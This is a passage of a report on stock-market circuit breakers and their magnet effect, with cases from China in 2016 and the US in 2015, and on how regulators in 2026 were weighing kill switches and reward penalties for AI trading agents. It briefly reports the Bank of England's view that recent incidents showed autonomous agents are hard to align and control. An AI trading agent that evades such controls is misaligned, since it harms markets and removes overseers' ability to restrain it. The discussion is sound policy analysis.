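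Chen and colleagues solved the model with and without a halt. According to MIT Sloan's account, the halt generally lowered share prices. Close to the threshold that triggers a halt, prices became much more volatile and trading surged, and the researchers found support for these predictions in real market data. In an earlier draft, Chen, Petukhov and Wang (2017) had concluded that having a halt makes the market more likely to reach that threshold. A halt can leave investors better or worse off, because it prevents useful trades as well as foolish ones.

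A rough calculation shows how strong the feedback could be. If an index moves at random, the probability that it will fall by a distance *d* at some point in the next hour is

p = 2Φ(−d/σ)

where σ is the standard deviation of its hourly move and Φ is the normal distribution function. Suppose that selling now costs a trader 0.2% because the order moves the price, while staying in through a halt costs 3% on average. Selling is worthwhile if 3% × p is more than 0.2%, which means whenever p is above 6.7%.

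| Hourly volatility | Chance of a halt with the index 2 points away | Trader's best choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0% | 4.6% | Hold |
| 1.2% | 9.6% | Sell |
| 2.0% | 31.7% | Sell |

A small rise in volatility is enough to make holders sell, and their sales raise volatility further. These figures are invented, and the calculation leaves out traders who would buy because they expect a rebound. But the threshold is public and the arithmetic is easy, so programs that do the same calculation could all decide to sell within the same second.

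### China's four days with a market-wide halt

China introduced a market-wide halt in January 2016. Trading stopped for 15 minutes if the CSI 300 index fell 5%, and for the rest of the day if it fell 7%. The index hit both limits on 4 January, the first trading day under the new rule. On 7 January, it fell 5% within 13 minutes of the opening and reached the 7% limit about two minutes after trading resumed. The regulator suspended the rule that evening.

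*Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* found that the halts failed to stabilise the market, delayed price discovery and contributed to volatility. The rule's design made this outcome more likely, because a further fall of 2.1% after the first halt was enough to close the market for the day. In the United States, the index has to fall another 6.5% after the first halt to trigger a second, and the second halt doesn't close the market for the day. Chinese investors who wanted to sell on 7 January had very little time to do so once trading resumed.

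*The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) studied Chinese shares that hit their own daily upper limit while the market was collapsing. By one of its measures, the pull of that limit was six times as strong when the index came within 3% of the market-wide trigger. The result comes from a small group of shares and concerns rising prices rather than a rush to sell. Individual investors do most of the trading in China, so the episode is weak evidence of how high-speed trading programs behave near a threshold.

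American single-share bands may not attract prices in the same way. Jonathan Brogaard and Kevin Roshak concluded in 2016 that these bands made extreme price moves rarer and less severe, as if traders became more careful near the limit. A less favourable analysis by SEC staff found a large number of limit states and pauses, many just after the market opened. Its data suggested that the bands had not reduced the number of clearly erroneous trades.

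*Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers*, a theoretical paper, reproduces the magnet effect and finds that triggering halts by volatility rather than price would weaken it. A volatility trigger could remove the fixed price that traders race to beat. But traders can also forecast volatility, and selling ahead of a halt increases volatility, so they might still have an incentive to sell early.

### The pauses of 24 August 2015

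On the morning of 24 August 2015, after a steep fall in Chinese share prices, American exchanges paused trading in individual securities almost 1,300 times. The pauses affected 471 stocks and funds, mostly exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of shares but trade like a single one. Some of these funds briefly sold for far less than the value of the shares they held.

Pauses in the trading of some shares had made the funds that held them harder to price. Suppose a fund holds ten shares that were each worth $10 the day before, so the fund was worth $100. Seven of them have fallen to $9 and the other three are paused. The fund is worth $93 if those three are still worth $10, $90 if they have fallen to $9, and $84 if they have fallen to $7. A market maker who can't tell which is true may bid less than $84 to be safe. When a fund trades below the value of its shares, arbitrageurs usually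 close the gap by buying the fund and selling the shares, but they can't sell shares that are paused.

The fund may then hit its own price band, which removes another price traders were relying on. A market-wide halt avoids this problem because everything stops together, but it also halts shares that were trading normally. Single-share pauses suit a faulty program that is selling one company's shares, but they work much less well when the whole market is falling.

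### Halts in simulated markets

Real halts are rare, and nobody can rerun a day without its halt, so simulation seems ideal for studying them. *Comparing effects of price limit and circuit breaker in stock exchanges* (2023) used an agent-based model in which mistaken sell orders start a crash. It compared a price limit, which lets trading continue within a range, with a circuit breaker, which stops trading. The two had much the same effect when they used the same price range and time period.

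The price limit worked less well if the exchange updated its range before traders cancelled their old orders. Sell orders then piled up at each successive lower limit, and buyers had to work through all of them before the price could recover. American price bands also move down with the market, so they could have the same problem. But the study covers only individual shares and falls caused by mistakes, and its traders follow fixed rules, so they cannot learn to sell early when they expect a halt.

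Research on learning traders has a different gap. Dou and colleagues' colluding speculators and Lopez-Lira's language-model traders both dealt in markets without halts. A useful experiment would train one group of agents with a halt and another without, then expose both to the same shock. Adding the halt only after training would miss the magnet effect, because the agents would not have adapted to the halt. The experiment should also vary the distance between the first and second thresholds, which differs greatly between China and the United States. It should include some slow buyers, because a five-minute pause would not bring in more buyers if everyone already responded within milliseconds.

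### What authorities were considering in 2026

Except for China's suspended halt and the proposed volatility trigger, the checks, bands, halts and kill switches described so far are in force and apply to AI traders as they do to any other program. In June 2026, Breeden suggested that Project Logos could also explore whether markets need additional guardrails, similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, to limit or stop trading market-wide if faulty AI models cause a meltdown. Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* made this sound further advanced than it was, because Breeden only raised the question and gave no thresholds or timetable.

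Existing halts stop the market whatever causes a crash. A new guardrail would help only if it acted earlier or more selectively, for instance by stopping every agent that runs on a faulty model. To do that, authorities would need to know which model was behind each order. RTS 6 requires firms to know which algorithm sent an order, but it was written before language models and does not require them to know whose AI model the algorithm uses. Stopping those agents would also remove their buy orders, perhaps when buyers are most needed.

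Breeden's other idea was to include public policy goals in what the agents try to achieve. For a reinforcement-learning agent, this could mean a reward such as

reward = profit − λ × (harm to the market)

Suppose an agent can save $50,000 by selling at once, but the sale would cost other traders $200,000. With λ = 0.1, the reward for selling is 50,000 − 20,000 = $30,000, so the agent sells. With λ = 0.3, the reward is −$10,000, so the agent waits. Hafsi and Vittori's execution agent had a similar penalty for using up depth, although the penalty was meant to help the agent learn. Measuring the harm requires knowing what the price would have been without the sale, which can be found in a simulator but not in a live market. Agents without the penalty would also earn more, so firms would have little reason to adopt it voluntarily.

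By November, the Bank of England was more worried about the agents themselves. According to its *Financial Stability Report* (2026), recent incidents had shown how hard it is to align and control agents, both individually and in groups. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the Bank's Financial Policy Committee still saw limited use of such agents in systemically important functions, but wanted safeguards to develop as firms give agents more authority. In an October survey by the Bank and the FCA, 46% of firms that completed the full questionnaire used agents that can act within defined restrictions, 22% used agents with conditional autonomy, and 2% used agents with broad autonomy. The survey covers financial services in general, not trading specifically.

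The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators across countries, began consulting in June on sound practices for adopting AI. Business Quarter counts 12 of them, covering areas such as management oversight, testing and incident management. They concern how firms run their AI systems and would not create a new brake for the market.

The EU has focused on how exchanges design their halts. In April 2025, ESMA sent the European Commission draft standards that would require every trading venue to set up trading halts, price collars or a similar mechanism, according to *ESMA’s Final Reports on Order Execution Policies* by the law firm CMS. The TRADE's *ESMA firms up rules of engagement amid market turbulence* adds that venues would have to take account of an instrument's liquidity, price level and volatility, and base changes on statistical evidence where possible. The standards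 would apply equally to people, simple programs and AI agents.

American regulators also rely on rules that apply to any technology. FINRA's guidance on Rule 15c3-5 does not mention AI. In 2025, the SEC withdrew a proposal on brokers' use of predictive technology, but that proposal dealt with conflicts of interest, not market stability.

### Are the existing rules enough?

There is a good case that existing controls are enough for AI traders. A limit on order size works the same way whether a person, a fixed rule or a language model chose the size. Knight and Citigroup lost money because they had not applied ordinary controls properly, and FINRA still finds similar weaknesses, so enforcing existing rules might prevent more damage than writing new ones. An AI-specific halt could also go wrong in ways nobody has tested, as China's halt did. In October 2025, Jonathan Hall told MPs that the Bank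 of England's job was to monitor whether AI was developing as expected and whether the Bank had overlooked a risk. If the Bank became concerned, it would usually speak to firms first and then to regulators, according to the Commons.

Breeden was less sure, because the existing rules were not designed with autonomous agents in mind. The rules are weakest against correlated selling. Suppose 100 firms each allow an agent to sell up to $50 million of shares in an hour. If all the agents react to the same headline, they can sell $5 billion, more than the $4.1 billion sale that preceded the flash crash, without breaching any firm's limit. Only the exchange's price bands and halts would then restrain the selling. Firms could reduce the pressure before it reached the exchange by staggering their risk limits and selling more slowly, but neither Rule 15c3-5 nor RTS 6 requires them to coordinate these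 measures.
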